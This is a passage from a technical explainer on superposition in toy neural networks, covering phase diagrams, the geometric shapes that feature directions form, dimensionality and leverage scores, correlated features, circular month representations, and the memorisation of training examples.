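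For comparison, "Toy Models of Superposition" calculated the losses of three candidate solutions, W = (1, 0), W = (0, 1) and W = (1, −1), and coloured each point by the one with the lowest loss. According to the formulas above, the sharing solution, W = (1, −1), has the lowest loss in a wedge that begins at p = 4/7 and equal importance, and widens as features become rarer. By p = 0.1, the wedge covers the whole range of importance tested. The trained networks gave a similar picture with blurrier boundaries.

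Elhage and colleagues use "phase change" to mean that the best solution jumps as p or the importance varies gradually. At equal importance, the antipodal pair has the lowest loss of the candidate solutions just below p = 4/7, and the extra feature has a weight of −1. Just above, a solution that drops the feature has the lowest loss, and the weight is 0. The lowest achievable loss doesn't jump at that point, because the two solutions have equal loss there, but its slope as a function of p changes abruptly from 0.38 to 0.05. Physicists call this a first-order transition. Strictly, phase changes in physics occur only in infinitely large systems, and Elhage and colleagues say that they use the term in the looser sense of a discontinuous change. The jump needn't carry over to large networks. With many features and dimensions, *Emergent phases of superposition* finds that the fraction of features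 represented rises continuously with width until it reaches 1.

With three features in two dimensions, the network can drop the extra feature, drop one of the two ordinary ones, or put two features in an antipodal pair and give the third its own dimension. We can reuse the losses from the two-feature case. If the extra feature is more important than the others, pairing the two ordinary ones gives a loss of p²/3, while pairing the extra one with either of them gives (1 + I)p²/6, which is larger. Dropping an ordinary feature also gives a lower loss than dropping the extra one. So among these options, the extra feature gets its own dimension whenever I is above 1. When I is below 1, it shares a dimension if the features are sparse enough and is dropped if they aren't. In the two-feature network, even a feature ten times as important as the other shares its dimension at p = 0.1, because there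 is no third feature to take its place in the pair.

Elhage and colleagues left one option out of this comparison, a triangle in which all three features overlap. For very sparse features of equal importance, a triangle of unit-length directions gives a loss of 3p²/8, slightly more than the p²/3 for a pair plus a separate dimension, so the omission probably matters little there. Still, the theoretical diagrams show the best of a few candidates, which isn't always the best solution overall.

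Bal gave all features equal importance, fixed the number of dimensions at 20, and varied the number of features from 20 to 160. With more features per dimension, superposition dominated at lower sparsity. The blog post *Superposition, Phase Diagrams, and Regularization* added weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, to the two-feature network without biases. The penalty is proportional to the total squared length of the directions, so an antipodal pair incurs twice the penalty of a single feature. A larger penalty shrank the region of sharing, and when features were also very sparse, the network represented neither of them. This is because representing a feature of importance 1 reduces the loss by at most p/3, which eventually drops below a fixed penalty as p falls.

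### McGrath's exact solution

McGrath calculated the loss exactly for the two-feature network without biases, in work published alongside the paper by Elhage and colleagues. The calculation treats the zeros in the input as spikes of probability and replaces each ReLU by integrating only over the region where its argument is positive. This let McGrath plot the loss as a surface over the two weights and look for its lowest points without relying on a list of candidates.

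Many of these lay near the candidates Elhage and colleagues had used, but not exactly on them. In part of the diagram, the lowest point moves smoothly from one arrangement towards another as sparsity changes. According to McGrath, this explains the blurry region where the three phases meet.

The solution missing from the original paper, in which both features point the same way, forms an extra phase in the diagram. Each output is then wrong by half the difference between the two features. At equal importance, the total expected squared error is p/3 − p²/4, the same as from dropping one feature and predicting its average. A network without biases has to output zero for a dropped feature, which raises the error to p/3, so pointing both features the same way is better. It also gives a lower error than the antipodal pair once p is above about 0.58. In a network with biases, it would only match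 dropping a feature at equal importance, and would be worse than dropping the less important one otherwise. The extra phase therefore seems to depend largely on the missing biases.

The change between the antipodal solution and this one appears to be discontinuous. For some combinations of sparsity and importance, the loss has two separate minima, not counting mirror images. Near a phase change, training can reach the lower minimum from a much smaller region of starting weights than the other. Trained networks may then settle in the worse solution, so a diagram made from them can differ from one made from the best possible weights.

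### Other activation functions

Power functions can also make sharing dimensions worthwhile. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner analysed a network without biases that raises each output to an odd power q, such as the cube, with features that vary symmetrically around zero. Cubing leaves a reading of 1 unchanged but reduces interference of 0.1 to 0.001. They measured how far the network can reduce the loss compared with outputting all zeros. Without overlap, or with a linear readout, the reduction is at most proportional to p·m, where p is the probability that a feature is active and m is the number of dimensions. With a power function and very sparse features, it is proportional to p·m^q, provided there are more than m^q features. Ignoring constant factors, a ten-dimensional network that cubes its outputs can then reduce the loss as much as a thousand-dimensional network without overlap. They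 prove matching upper and lower limits only when p is below about 1/m^q, and a gap between the limits remains for denser features.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, the paper that grew out of the replication at Redwood Research, studied a network with a different task. It has to predict a single number, Σ v_i x_i², by squaring the values of m hidden neurons and adding them up. The coefficient v_i plays the role of importance. For independent features with mean 0 and variance 1, the expected loss is

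L = (κ − 1) Σ_i (‖W_i‖² − v_i)² + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)²

where κ is the kurtosis, the average fourth power of a feature. It is 3 for a bell curve and higher for features that are usually near zero and occasionally large. The formula again sets feature benefit against interference, but now the balance between them depends on the data. At κ = 3 both sums have the same weight, as in the linear model, and sharing gains nothing. Above 3, feature benefit counts for more and features of intermediate importance share dimensions. A feature that is active with probability p and spread evenly around zero when active has a kurtosis of 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. The closeness to 4/7 is probably a coincidence, since the two networks do different things.

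Scherlis and colleagues explain the result by the returns on capacity, their name for feature dimensionality. When features are dense (high p), each additional fraction of a dimension reduces the loss by more than the one before, so it is best to give a feature a whole dimension or none. Their phase diagram therefore has a sharp line at high p between dropped features and features with their own dimension. When features are sparse (low p), the returns diminish, so it is better to spread dimensions over several features until a little more capacity would reduce the loss equally for each. A feature's share of a dimension then rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as the feature becomes more important.

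They then trained both their own network and the one designed by Elhage and colleagues with the square, the ReLU and the GeLU (a smoothed version of the ReLU) as activation functions. Their own network gave diagrams of the same general shape with all three. In the network of Elhage and colleagues, features had a dimensionality close to 1/2 across a large region of the diagram, presumably because they formed antipodal pairs. With six features in three dimensions, a feature in that network shared its dimension even when it was orders of magnitude more important than the others, but with six features in five dimensions it did not.

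The errors caused by antipodal pairs suggest an explanation, at least for the ReLU. Six features fit exactly into three dimensions as three pairs, which cause errors only when both members of a pair are active. If the important feature had a dimension to itself, the other five would have to share two dimensions, and either some would interfere even when active alone or the model would have to drop one. The expected error would then be proportional to p rather than p², so when features are rare, a separate dimension is worthwhile only if the important feature matters vastly more than the rest. With five dimensions, two ordinary features can share one, leaving a dimension for each of the other four features, including the important one.

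## The shapes that feature directions form in training

When features differ in importance, the arrangement a network learns depends partly on which of them matter most. Elhage and colleagues removed this complication by making all features equally important, equally sparse and independent. Even then, a network often drops some features and sorts the rest into small groups, whose directions form regular shapes such as triangles and pentagons.

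### Dimensions per feature

The main experiment used 400 features and 30 dimensions, and varied how sparse the features were. The exact sizes matter little as long as there are many more features than dimensions. Adding features then changes almost nothing, and doubling the dimensions doubles the number of features the network learns.

To count the represented features, Elhage and colleagues added up the squared lengths of all the directions, which are about 1 for represented features and 0 for dropped ones. Dividing the number of dimensions by this total gives the average number of dimensions per feature, m/Σ‖W_i‖². (The count is less accurate when features are crowded, because their directions lengthen. A pentagon with squared length 1.37 counts as nearly seven features.)

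As features become sparser, this average stays near 1 for a while, and then near 1/2 over a wide range of sparsity. At 1/2, the network stores 60 features as 30 antipodal pairs and drops the other 340.

The average hides differences between features, so Elhage and colleagues also calculated each feature's dimensionality at every level of sparsity. Dropped features have a dimensionality of zero, and the other values cluster at five fractions, each of which corresponds to a shape.

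| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature | Dot products with the others, at length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 (three times) |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 (twice) |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 (once) |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 (twice), −0.81 (twice) |
| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 | 0.33 (twice), 0.14 (twice), −0.33 (once), −0.80 (twice) |

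Each fraction is the number of dimensions divided by the number of features that share them. In a tetrahedron, for example, a feature has a dot product of −1/3 with each of the other three, so its dimensionality is 1/(1 + 3 × 1/9) = 3/4.

A fraction alone doesn't identify a shape, since eight features at the corners of a cube would also have a dimensionality of 3/8. To see the shapes, Elhage and colleagues drew graphs that connect two features whenever their directions aren't orthogonal.

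No cluster appears at 1, although the average stays at 1 when features are dense. If features are always active, each output stays close to 0.5, so the ReLU has no negative values to remove and the network behaves like the linear model. Because all features matter equally, storing 30 mixtures of the 400 features then works as well as storing 30 single features. The squared lengths still add up to 30, so the average is 1, but a typical feature has a dimensionality of only 30/400, or 0.075.

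### Points on a sphere

Several of these shapes are solutions to the Thomson problem from the previous section, in which electrons repel each other. Four electrons form a tetrahedron, six form an octahedron, and eight form a square antiprism, which looks like a cube with its top face turned by 45 degrees. Square antiprisms are otherwise fairly obscure, so finding them in a neural network was a strong hint of a connection to the Thomson problem.

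When a single feature is active, the interference term ReLU(W_i · W_j)² acts as a repulsion between feature directions, viewed as points on a sphere. This explains why an antiprism is better than a cube. Each corner of a cube has a dot product of 1/3 with its three neighbours, so the squares of its positive overlaps add up to 0.33. Turning one face to form an antiprism reduces this sum to 0.26. The sum that includes negative overlaps stays the same, but the ReLU removes those overlaps.

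Unlike electrons, these points stop repelling each other once they are 90 degrees apart. With at most 2m features in m dimensions, many arrangements have no positive overlaps, and all of them have the same loss when only one feature is active. Which arrangement the model learns then depends on the errors that occur when two or more features are active.

Elhage and colleagues give an argument for triangles and tetrahedra in this range. A network that stores three features in two dimensions has to ignore one input direction. If the features are equally important and sparse, they argue, the best direction to ignore is (1, 1, 1), because all three features are rarely active together. Projecting the three features onto the plane perpendicular to that direction gives an equilateral triangle, and the same procedure with four features gives a tetrahedron.

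The losses in the previous section don't quite support this, because for very sparse features a triangle is slightly worse than an antipodal pair with a separate dimension for the third feature. But training can still settle on the triangle because it is a local minimum, where turning any of its directions by a small amount increases the loss.

### Why the shapes stay small

The solution to the Thomson problem for five points is a triangular bipyramid, with a triangle around the equator and a point at each pole. The three features in the triangle each have a dimensionality of 2/3 and the two at the poles each have 1/2, the same values as in a separate triangle and a separate antipodal pair. No cluster appears at 3/5, the value each feature would have if all five shared the three dimensions equally. The two groups don't interfere because the line through the poles is at right angles to the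 plane of the triangle.

Seven points in three dimensions form a pentagonal bipyramid, where five features have a dimensionality of 2/5 and two have 1/2, rather than all seven having 3/7. An octahedron is three antipodal pairs at right angles. Mathematicians call a shape assembled from pieces in orthogonal subspaces a tegum product. Elhage and colleagues suggest that solutions in higher dimensions are often tegum products of pieces with one, two or three dimensions. This would explain why three-dimensional shapes appear in a 30-dimensional layer.

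To see the advantage of small pieces, suppose 60 features with directions of length 1 share 30 dimensions equally. Each has a dimensionality of 1/2, so its squared overlaps with the other 59 must add up to 1 however the directions are arranged. In an antipodal pair, a single overlap of −1 makes up the whole sum, and it causes no error unless both features are active. If the sum were instead spread evenly over the other 59 features, each overlap would have a size of about 0.13, and roughly half would be positive. One active feature would then cause small false readings for about 30 others. Without a bias to suppress these readings, the squared errors would add up to about half the square of the active feature's value.

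Trained networks don't always form such clean shapes. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah, who co-wrote the paper, later reported that the shapes are often cleaner when more features compete for the same dimensions, especially if the features are very sparse. Longer training also seemed to help.

### Why the dimensionalities add up to m

Fred Zhang, a doctoral student at Berkeley, explained in a comment published with the paper why feature dimensionalities add up to about m when features are packed efficiently. He used the leverage score, a quantity from numerical linear algebra that measures how much one vector contributes to the span of a set of vectors.

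For any vector x in the hidden layer, we can calculate how much of the total squared overlap with x comes from feature i:

(W_i · x)² / Σ_j (W_j · x)²

The leverage score of feature i is the largest value this fraction takes over all x. The feature's dimensionality is the fraction's value when x is the feature's own direction, Ŵ_i, so it can't exceed the leverage score.

If the directions span the whole layer, solving for the best x gives a leverage score of W_i^T (WW^T)^(−1) W_i. The scores of all features sum to the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of (WW^T)^(−1) WW^T, which is the m-by-m identity matrix. The leverage scores therefore add up to exactly m, and the dimensionalities add up to at most m.

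The two quantities are equal when the directions are spread evenly, so that Σ_j (W_j · x)² is the same for every x of length 1. The fraction is then largest when x points along W_i. Zhang proposed this even spread as a precise meaning for "packed efficiently". The directions only need to be spread evenly within each orthogonal piece, and Shi and colleagues give the same condition for the total to reach its limit. In the triangular bipyramid, for example, the sum is 3/2 for every x of length 1 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line through the poles. The dimensionalities are the reciprocals, 2/3 and 1/2, and they add up to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3.

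The two directions from the first section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), are packed inefficiently. The vector (1, −0.75) overlaps with the first direction but not the second, so the first feature has a leverage score of 1. By the same reasoning, so does the second. But each feature has a dimensionality of only 1/(1 + 0.36) = 0.74, so their dimensionalities add up to 1.47 instead of 2.

### Sudden jumps during training

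Elhage and colleagues also tracked the dimensionality of every feature during training, in a network whose features all end up in antipodal pairs. The features reach their final dimensionality of 1/2 through sudden changes, with some jumping from one value to another and some swapping places. The loss drops suddenly at the same moments, by very little at the first jump and by more at the second.

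Elhage and colleagues call these changes "energy level jumps". They suspect, but didn't test, that the smooth loss curves of larger networks consist of many such jumps, each too small to see. If larger networks also have separate minima like those McGrath found in the two-feature network, features may jump when the weights move from one minimum to another.

In a network with three hidden dimensions, one can watch the feature directions move during training. Elhage and colleagues trained such a network on six features in two sets of three, where the features in each set are always active together. (The next section covers such correlated features.) The loss curve has distinct stages, and each corresponds to a simple geometric change. The network first learns a linear solution, roughly the one principal component analysis would give. The feature directions then split apart into better, nonlinear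 arrangements.

The middle of the path varies between runs. Some networks move straight into an antiprism, while others arrange their features in antipodal pairs, presumably depending on which is closer. The path shown in the paper ends in an octahedron, where each antipodal pair contains one feature from each set. This makes sense because two features from the same set, if paired, would interfere whenever that set was active.

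### Why polygons appear in a certain order

Chen and colleagues studied the order of such stages in a smaller network, with six features in two dimensions and exactly one feature active per input. They used their formula for the loss to look for critical points, which are settings of the weights and biases where the gradient is zero. Training slows near these points and may stop there.

Regular polygons with four to eight corners have been proved to be critical points, with any remaining features dropped. For six features, 18 families of critical points have been catalogued. Many are variants of the square in which a large negative bias keeps one or more of the four outputs at zero.

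| Arrangement | Loss | Learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Square, with the average as the output for one of the two dropped features | 0.104 | about 5 (estimated) |
| Pentagon, with zero as the output for the dropped feature | 0.069 | 7 |
| Pentagon, with the average as the output for the dropped feature | 0.062 | 8.5 |
| Hexagon | 0.048 | 8.5 |

The learning coefficient measures how precisely the weights and biases must be set to achieve a given loss. In simple cases, it is half the number of independent ways to change them that affect the loss. This network has 12 weights and 6 biases, or 18 parameters in total. Rotating all the feature directions together never changes the loss, so for the hexagon, 17 independent changes affect the loss and the coefficient is 8.5.

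In a pentagon, the output for the sixth feature stays at zero as long as its bias is negative enough and its direction is short. Small changes to that bias or to the direction's two coordinates therefore have no effect. That leaves 14 independent ways of changing the parameters that do have an effect, which gives a coefficient of 7. If the output is instead the feature's average value, the bias must be exactly 1/12 and the direction must be zero, so the coefficient is 8.5 again.

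Chen and colleagues combined the loss and the learning coefficient using Bayesian statistics. Instead of training one network, a Bayesian analysis considers all possible settings of the weights and biases and gives each a probability, based on a prior assumption and on how well it fits the data. With N training examples, most of the probability lies near the critical point with the lowest value of

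N L + λ log N + c

where L is the loss, λ is the learning coefficient and c is a constant that depends mainly on the prior. For large N, the first term grows much faster than the second. A simple solution with a higher loss can therefore be the most probable when there are few examples, but a more complex solution with a lower loss takes over as the number increases.

The hexagon's loss is 0.02055 lower than that of the pentagon with a zero output for the dropped feature, but its coefficient is 1.5 higher and its constant is 2.75 higher. The two solutions are equally probable when 0.02055N = 1.5 log N + 2.75, which gives N ≈ 601 examples. Chen and colleagues checked this by sampling from the Bayesian distribution for datasets of different sizes. The hexagon became more probable than the pentagon at between 600 and 700 examples, close to the prediction. Below about 400 examples, the samples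 were hard to classify reliably.

The same critical points appear in ordinary training, where the number of examples stays fixed while the weights change over time. Chen and colleagues started 400 training runs from random samples of the Bayesian distribution for 100 examples, and the loss levelled off at values that matched the catalogue. They started other runs close to a square. In a typical one, the network began with only three working outputs and a loss of about 0.15, then formed a complete square with a loss of 0.104, and finally a pentagon with a loss of 0.069. The estimated learning coefficient rose each time the loss dropped.

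Chen and colleagues therefore proposed that whenever training moves from one critical point to another, the Bayesian distribution makes the same move at some number of examples. If we ignore the constants, this predicts that the learning coefficient should rise whenever the loss falls, and that each step should reduce the loss by less per unit of added complexity than the step before. The later part of the sequence they observed fits the second prediction. Moving from the square to the first pentagon in the table reduces the loss by about 0.018 per unit, and moving on to the second pentagon reduces it by about 0.005.

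The evidence for the proposal is limited. Many of the learning coefficients for squares are estimates, and the estimation method gave impossible negative values for some of the least constrained solutions. The analysis was inconclusive for two of the observed moves between incomplete squares, because the Bayesian change would happen with so few examples that small errors in the constants matter. Under the proposal, a Bayesian change also need not happen in training. Chen and colleagues never saw a training run move from a pentagon to a hexagon, even though the hexagon has the lower loss.

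### Whether the shapes carry over to other networks

Elhage and colleagues wrote that some of this geometric structure seemed "too elegant to be true", and that there was a good chance it was at least partly peculiar to the toy model. They expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less certain that the same shapes and sudden jumps in training would.

Later work gives good reasons for this doubt. Shi and colleagues point out that the shapes depend on the training objective. Scherlis and colleagues studied a network that squares its hidden neurons, and it tends to put many features into one large overlapping group where the ReLU model would form several small shapes. Language models also represent some things along curves or in several dimensions. For example, they arrange the days of the week in a circle, which doesn't fit the idea that every feature is a single corner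 of a shape.

The shapes may also matter less in large networks, even within the toy model. *Emergent phases of superposition* associates them with networks that have only a few dimensions and a few active features. For networks with 10,000 features, it treats interference as random noise, and this reproduces how the loss changes with the number of dimensions. The approximation ignores any fine structure in the directions and slightly overestimates the loss when the network represents every feature. This gap disappears as the networks grow, so any remaining structure seems to have little effect on the loss in large networks.

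## Unequal features, correlated features and small training sets

Regular shapes such as the pentagon form when all features are equally common, equally important and independent. Features of real data rarely meet these conditions, because some are far more common than others and many tend to occur together, as fur and ears do in photographs. Elhage and colleagues tested several small cases of this kind, but wrote that they were far from a comprehensive theory.

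### One rarer feature in a pentagon

"Toy Models of Superposition" starts with five features in two dimensions, each active with probability 0.05, so that their directions form a regular pentagon. It then varies how often one feature is active. When that feature becomes more common, the pentagon stretches and the other four directions move away from that feature's direction. When it becomes rarer, they move towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement changes abruptly to two pairs of opposite directions, and the network no longer represents the rare feature.

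The formulas for two features in one dimension suggest why. Dropping a feature and predicting its average gives an error of 0.0160 when the feature is active with probability 0.05, but only 0.0066 when the probability is 0.02. The two antipodal pairs together cause an error of only about 0.0017. If a fifth feature is rare enough, representing it therefore adds more error through interference with the other four than it removes.

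Training doesn't easily move a network from one arrangement to the other, so some networks end up with the worse of the two. Elhage and colleagues plotted the losses of these networks as well, which gave them one curve for the pentagon and another for the pairs. The curves cross where the best arrangement changes. They found it promising that unequal features seem to bend the regular shapes, or cause a switch between them, instead of producing something entirely different. The evidence for this comes from varying one feature in a very small network.

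### Features that occur together or exclude each other

Elhage and colleagues made correlated features by grouping features into sets and using a single random draw to decide whether all the features in a set were active. The values of the active features still varied independently. They made features that exclude each other by allowing at most one feature in a set to be active at a time.

Two features in one dimension show how much this matters. The network can point them in opposite directions, drop one, or point both the same way, so that each output is the average of the two. If each feature is active with probability p = 0.05, the expected squared errors are:

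| The two features are | Opposite directions | One feature dropped | Same direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| independent | 0.0008 | 0.0160 | 0.0160 |
| always active together | 0.0167 | 0.0160 | 0.0042 |
| never active together | 0 | 0.0160 | 0.0167 |

If the features always occur together, opposite directions make them cancel every time they are active, so the error is p/3 instead of p²/3. Pointing them the same way reduces the error to p/12, because each output is then wrong by only half the difference between the two values. If the features never occur together, opposite directions cause no error.

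With more than one dimension, a network can represent correlated features with less interference. In networks with two dimensions and two sets of two correlated features, the features in each set end up at right angles, so they don't interfere with each other. When the features in each set exclude each other instead, they end up in opposite directions.

Three sets of two correlated features are too many for two dimensions to keep every set at right angles. The network then arranges the six features in a hexagon, with the members of each set side by side. The pentagon example shows why side by side is better than far apart: two neighbours at full strength gave a squared error of only 0.4, against 2.2 for two non-neighbours. (Elhage and colleagues note that six independent features would not form such a hexagon, although it had the lowest loss in Chen and colleagues' data, where exactly one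 feature was active at a time.)

If there is too little room even for this, the network merges the two features. It represents their sum, (x_1 + x_2)/√2, which is the pair's first principal component, and ignores their difference. Elhage and colleagues watched this happen in the six-feature network as they made the features more common:

| Probability that a pair is active | Arrangement |
|---|---|
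| up to about 0.05 | hexagon, no pair merged |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | one pair merged |
| 0.15 to 0.2 | two pairs merged |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | all three pairs merged |
| above about 0.5 | equivalent to principal component analysis |

The trade-off resembles the choice between dropping a feature and letting it share a dimension. Merging a pair causes an error whenever the pair is active, while keeping six separate directions adds interference only when two pairs are active at once. Merging is therefore a poor choice when features are rare, but it improves as they become more common.

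The tendency towards right angles persists in a larger network with two sets of ten correlated features and ten dimensions. Each set forms a nearly orthogonal basis, and almost all the overlap is between the two sets. Elhage and colleagues raised the possibility that real networks do the same, in which case researchers could analyse inputs of one kind, such as pictures of animals, as though there were no superposition.

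Correlations between features also make their arrangement more repeatable across training runs. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares networks trained from ten different random seeds by correlating their tables of angles between feature directions. With six features in two dimensions, the average correlation between two networks was 0.18 for uncorrelated features, 0.47 for features correlated in pairs and 0.92 when the correlations extended across all the features. With 90 features in 30 dimensions, the values were 0.17, 0.25 and 0.80. So strong correlations mostly determine which features overlap, while in data with little structure this is largely left to chance during training.

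### When interference helps

In these experiments, the network overlaps correlated features only when it has too few dimensions to keep them separate. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) argues that such overlap can also be useful, because the presence of one feature is evidence for the other.

The simplest case is a pair of features that always have the same value. A linear network can store both in one dimension by giving each a weight of 0.71. Half of each output then comes from the feature itself and half from interference from the other, and both outputs are exactly right.

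The same thing can happen with many features. The best linear network projects its input onto the m directions along which the data vary most. If the data vary along no more than m directions, the network reconstructs every feature exactly, and the interference in output i is

(1 − ‖W_i‖²) x_i

where x_i is now measured from its average. A direction shorter than 1 passes on only part of its feature's value, and the interference supplies precisely the missing part. Elhage and colleagues' correlated pairs don't have this property. Their members are active together but take independent values, so the differences between them carry a lot of variance, and merging a pair loses that information.

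Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of superposition by the type of readout that can recover a feature. In linear superposition, the feature's direction overlaps with others, but a linear readout still recovers its value to within a chosen error. In nonlinear superposition, only a nonlinear readout can recover it that accurately. An antipodal pair of rare, independent features is in nonlinear superposition, because the best linear readout explains only half of each feature's variance.

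They first trained networks on twelve artificial features that stand for the months. To generate each input, they picked a point on the calendar, added random blur, and made the months near that point the most likely to be active. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network arranges the months in a circle, as a linear network does. If the data were perfectly cyclic, a linear network with two dimensions would give each month a squared length of 1/6. Each month would then supply only a sixth of its own output, and the other months would supply the rest.

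From six to ten dimensions, the ReLU network arranges the months in antipodal pairs instead of a circle, while the linear network continues to follow the principal components. Six is the smallest number of dimensions in which twelve features can form pairs at right angles to one another. With twelve dimensions, each month has its own dimension and no circle remains. For data arranged in a figure of eight or on a sphere, the two kinds of network also resembled each other at two or three dimensions and differed at larger widths.

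### Learning from real text

To get realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues built the toy model's inputs from real text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words in a set of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words like "the" and "of", and turned each block of 20 lines or paragraphs into a list of ones and zeros that records which of these words appear. Each word is a feature, so the researchers still know which features each input contains. The network is the same as Elhage and colleagues'.

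In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the months again form a circle when projected onto their two main principal components. Seasonal words lie near the months they occur with, such as "Christmas" near "December". When both words are present, interference from "December" strengthens the output for "Christmas". When a text mentions all twelve months, their contributions nearly cancel, so they don't produce a false "Christmas".

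A linear readout explains 98% of the variance in the months (R² = 0.98), and Prieto and colleagues conclude that the months are in linear superposition. This is weaker evidence for helpful interference than it sounds, because their definition requires only some overlap between directions. A common word with a dimension almost to itself would also have a high R².

The comparison of words with and without context is more convincing. The network reconstructs "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members better when other words are present. Their R² is above 0.5 in ordinary text but close to zero when each is the only word in the input. If interference were only noise, the network would recover each word best on its own. The other words improve the reconstruction of "Beatles" in 81% of the test samples that contain it. "Christmas" on its own gets an output of only 0.2 instead of 1, and context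 helps it in 81% of samples too.

The ReLU still matters here because, with a negative bias, it can keep the output for "Beatles" at zero when a text about 1960s pop music never mentions them. The same bias makes the network likely to miss a word in an unusual context. For example, it recovers "mbar", a unit of air pressure, only when words such as "barometric" also appear.

How much a network relies on helpful interference depends on its width. With 200 dimensions, the word directions form clear clusters of related words, such as sports or proper names, but the clusters are weaker with 800. Groups of words also lose their structure at different widths. As the network widens, the months become orthogonal while the Roman numerals are still arranged in order.

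Adding weight decay, the penalty on large weights, brings the clusters back. Filtering out interference with a ReLU requires directions with a length of about 1, so the total squared length for n features is about n. Projecting onto m principal components needs a total of only m. For 10,000 words in 200 dimensions, the totals are about 10,000 and 200, so weight decay strongly favours the projection. Language models are usually trained with weight decay, which may be one reason related features often cluster in them.

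In the text experiment, Prieto and colleagues used a network with 800 dimensions and an R² threshold of 0.5. They classed only the 522 most frequent words as in linear superposition, and 4,073 others as in nonlinear superposition. Presumably neither the linear nor the nonlinear readout met the threshold for the remaining words, about 5,400 of them. Even words with an R² below 0.3 form sensible clusters, because the network places them near the words they occur with. Sensible clusters of feature directions therefore don't prove that the network can recover those features.

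Prieto and colleagues don't have a full mathematical account of when a network will use interference rather than filter it out. Their text data also omit word order, and so capture only part of what a language model has to represent.

### Where the circle of months comes from

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, reached a similar explanation for the circle by studying word embeddings, which depend on how often each pair of words occurs close together. Suppose that how often two months occur together depends only on the time between them, so that January and March occur together as often as June and August. Each row of the co-occurrence table is then the previous row shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are sine and cosine waves. The slowest pair, with one cycle per year, gives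 month t the coordinates cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12), so the months lie on a circle.

Real text only roughly fits this description. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) tests it on 17 million words of Wikipedia. The two largest components form a circle, but their strengths are 2.17 and 1.59, whereas perfect symmetry would make them equal. Because the word "may" is usually a verb, keeping only the 16% of its occurrences that look like dates improved the match between predicted and actual similarities from 0.90 to 0.96.

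When Karkada and colleagues deleted every sentence that mentions two months, the months still formed a circle in embeddings of moderate size. They attribute this to the many other words whose frequency changes with the season. January and February still occur with the same winter words, which is enough to place them close together. This explanation fits the way "Christmas" and "summer" line up with the months in Prieto and colleagues' network.

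Some circles form without correlated inputs. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 113 (starting again from zero after 112), using each pair of numbers only once so that no two were correlated. The numbers still formed circles. Another network learned whether one American city lies north, south, east or west of another, and the cities formed a map. In these cases, the network represents a few quantities it needs for the task, such as latitude and longitude, and plotting them shows the shape.

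To check this, the researchers kept only the directions in the city embeddings that encode the coordinates. Accuracy fell only from 98% to 93%, but it fell to 22% when they removed those directions instead. A circle or a map in a trained network can therefore mean either that many correlated features share a few dimensions or that the network represents only a few features, each with its own direction. One has to look at the data and the task to tell which.

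### Measuring which features share a subspace

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure such groups from the weights. Features may share dimensions because they are related, as the days of the week are, or because they rarely occur together and sharing saves space. The usual overlap matrix W^T W compares features two at a time, and its pattern is hard to see when the features are in random order. The paper instead uses the m-by-m matrix F = WW^T, which doesn't depend on the order.

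The eigenvalues of F measure how crowded each part of the hidden layer is. In the triangular bipyramid, they are the two sums from the previous section, 3/2 in the plane of the triangle and 2 along the line through the poles. For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate what fraction of its squared length lies in each eigenvalue's subspace. A feature in the triangle lies entirely in the first subspace, and a feature at a pole lies entirely in the second.

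The two overlapping directions from the first section, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), behave differently. Here F has eigenvalues 1.6 and 0.4, and each feature has 80% of its squared length in the first subspace and 20% in the second. The average eigenvalue, weighted by these shares, is 0.8 × 1.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 1.36. Dividing each feature's squared length of 1 by this average gives its dimensionality, 1/1.36 = 0.74, as before.

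Ivanov and colleagues prove that if the dimensionalities add up to m, every feature must lie entirely in one of these subspaces. In 3,200 training runs with 1,024 features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, the total was always close to m, with a small gap for very sparse features. These runs used features of equal importance and sparsity, but a short appendix reports the same general pattern for unequal sparsity.

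The measure has limits for this purpose. Thirty antipodal pairs at right angles to one another all have the eigenvalue 2, so they fall into a single subspace and the measure doesn't separate one pair from another. It also uses only the weights, so three unrelated features placed in a triangle to save space look the same as three related ones. Telling these cases apart still requires information about the data. Nobody has yet shown that dimensionalities add up to m in large trained networks.

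### Storing examples instead of features

Elhage and colleagues trained their networks on new random inputs at every step. Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, instead trained the toy model on a fixed set of T examples. They usually used two hidden dimensions, and they rescaled every example to length 1. Each of the 10,000 features was active with probability 0.001, so an example had about ten active features, and two examples shared one only about 1% of the time.

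With few training examples, the feature directions look disordered, but the hidden vectors h of the T training examples form the corners of a regular polygon. The network has stored the examples in superposition instead of the features. This is an ideal case for superposition because only one example is present at a time, so examples can't interfere by occurring together.

The method used for the pentagon also explains how two dimensions can hold so many examples. Suppose no two examples share a feature, and let c be the cosine of the angle between neighbouring hidden vectors. If each hidden vector has squared length 1/(1 − c), and a feature with value v in its example has a bias of −vc/(1 − c), then the output for that feature is exactly v for its own example and zero for all the others. This bias distorted weak values when the network stored features, but that problem doesn't arise here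 because an example always appears at full strength. With unlimited numerical precision, the network could store any number of such examples. However, the vectors must get longer as examples are added, from 1.2 for five examples to 6.8 for thirty. In the trained networks, the lengths peaked at around thirty examples and then fell.

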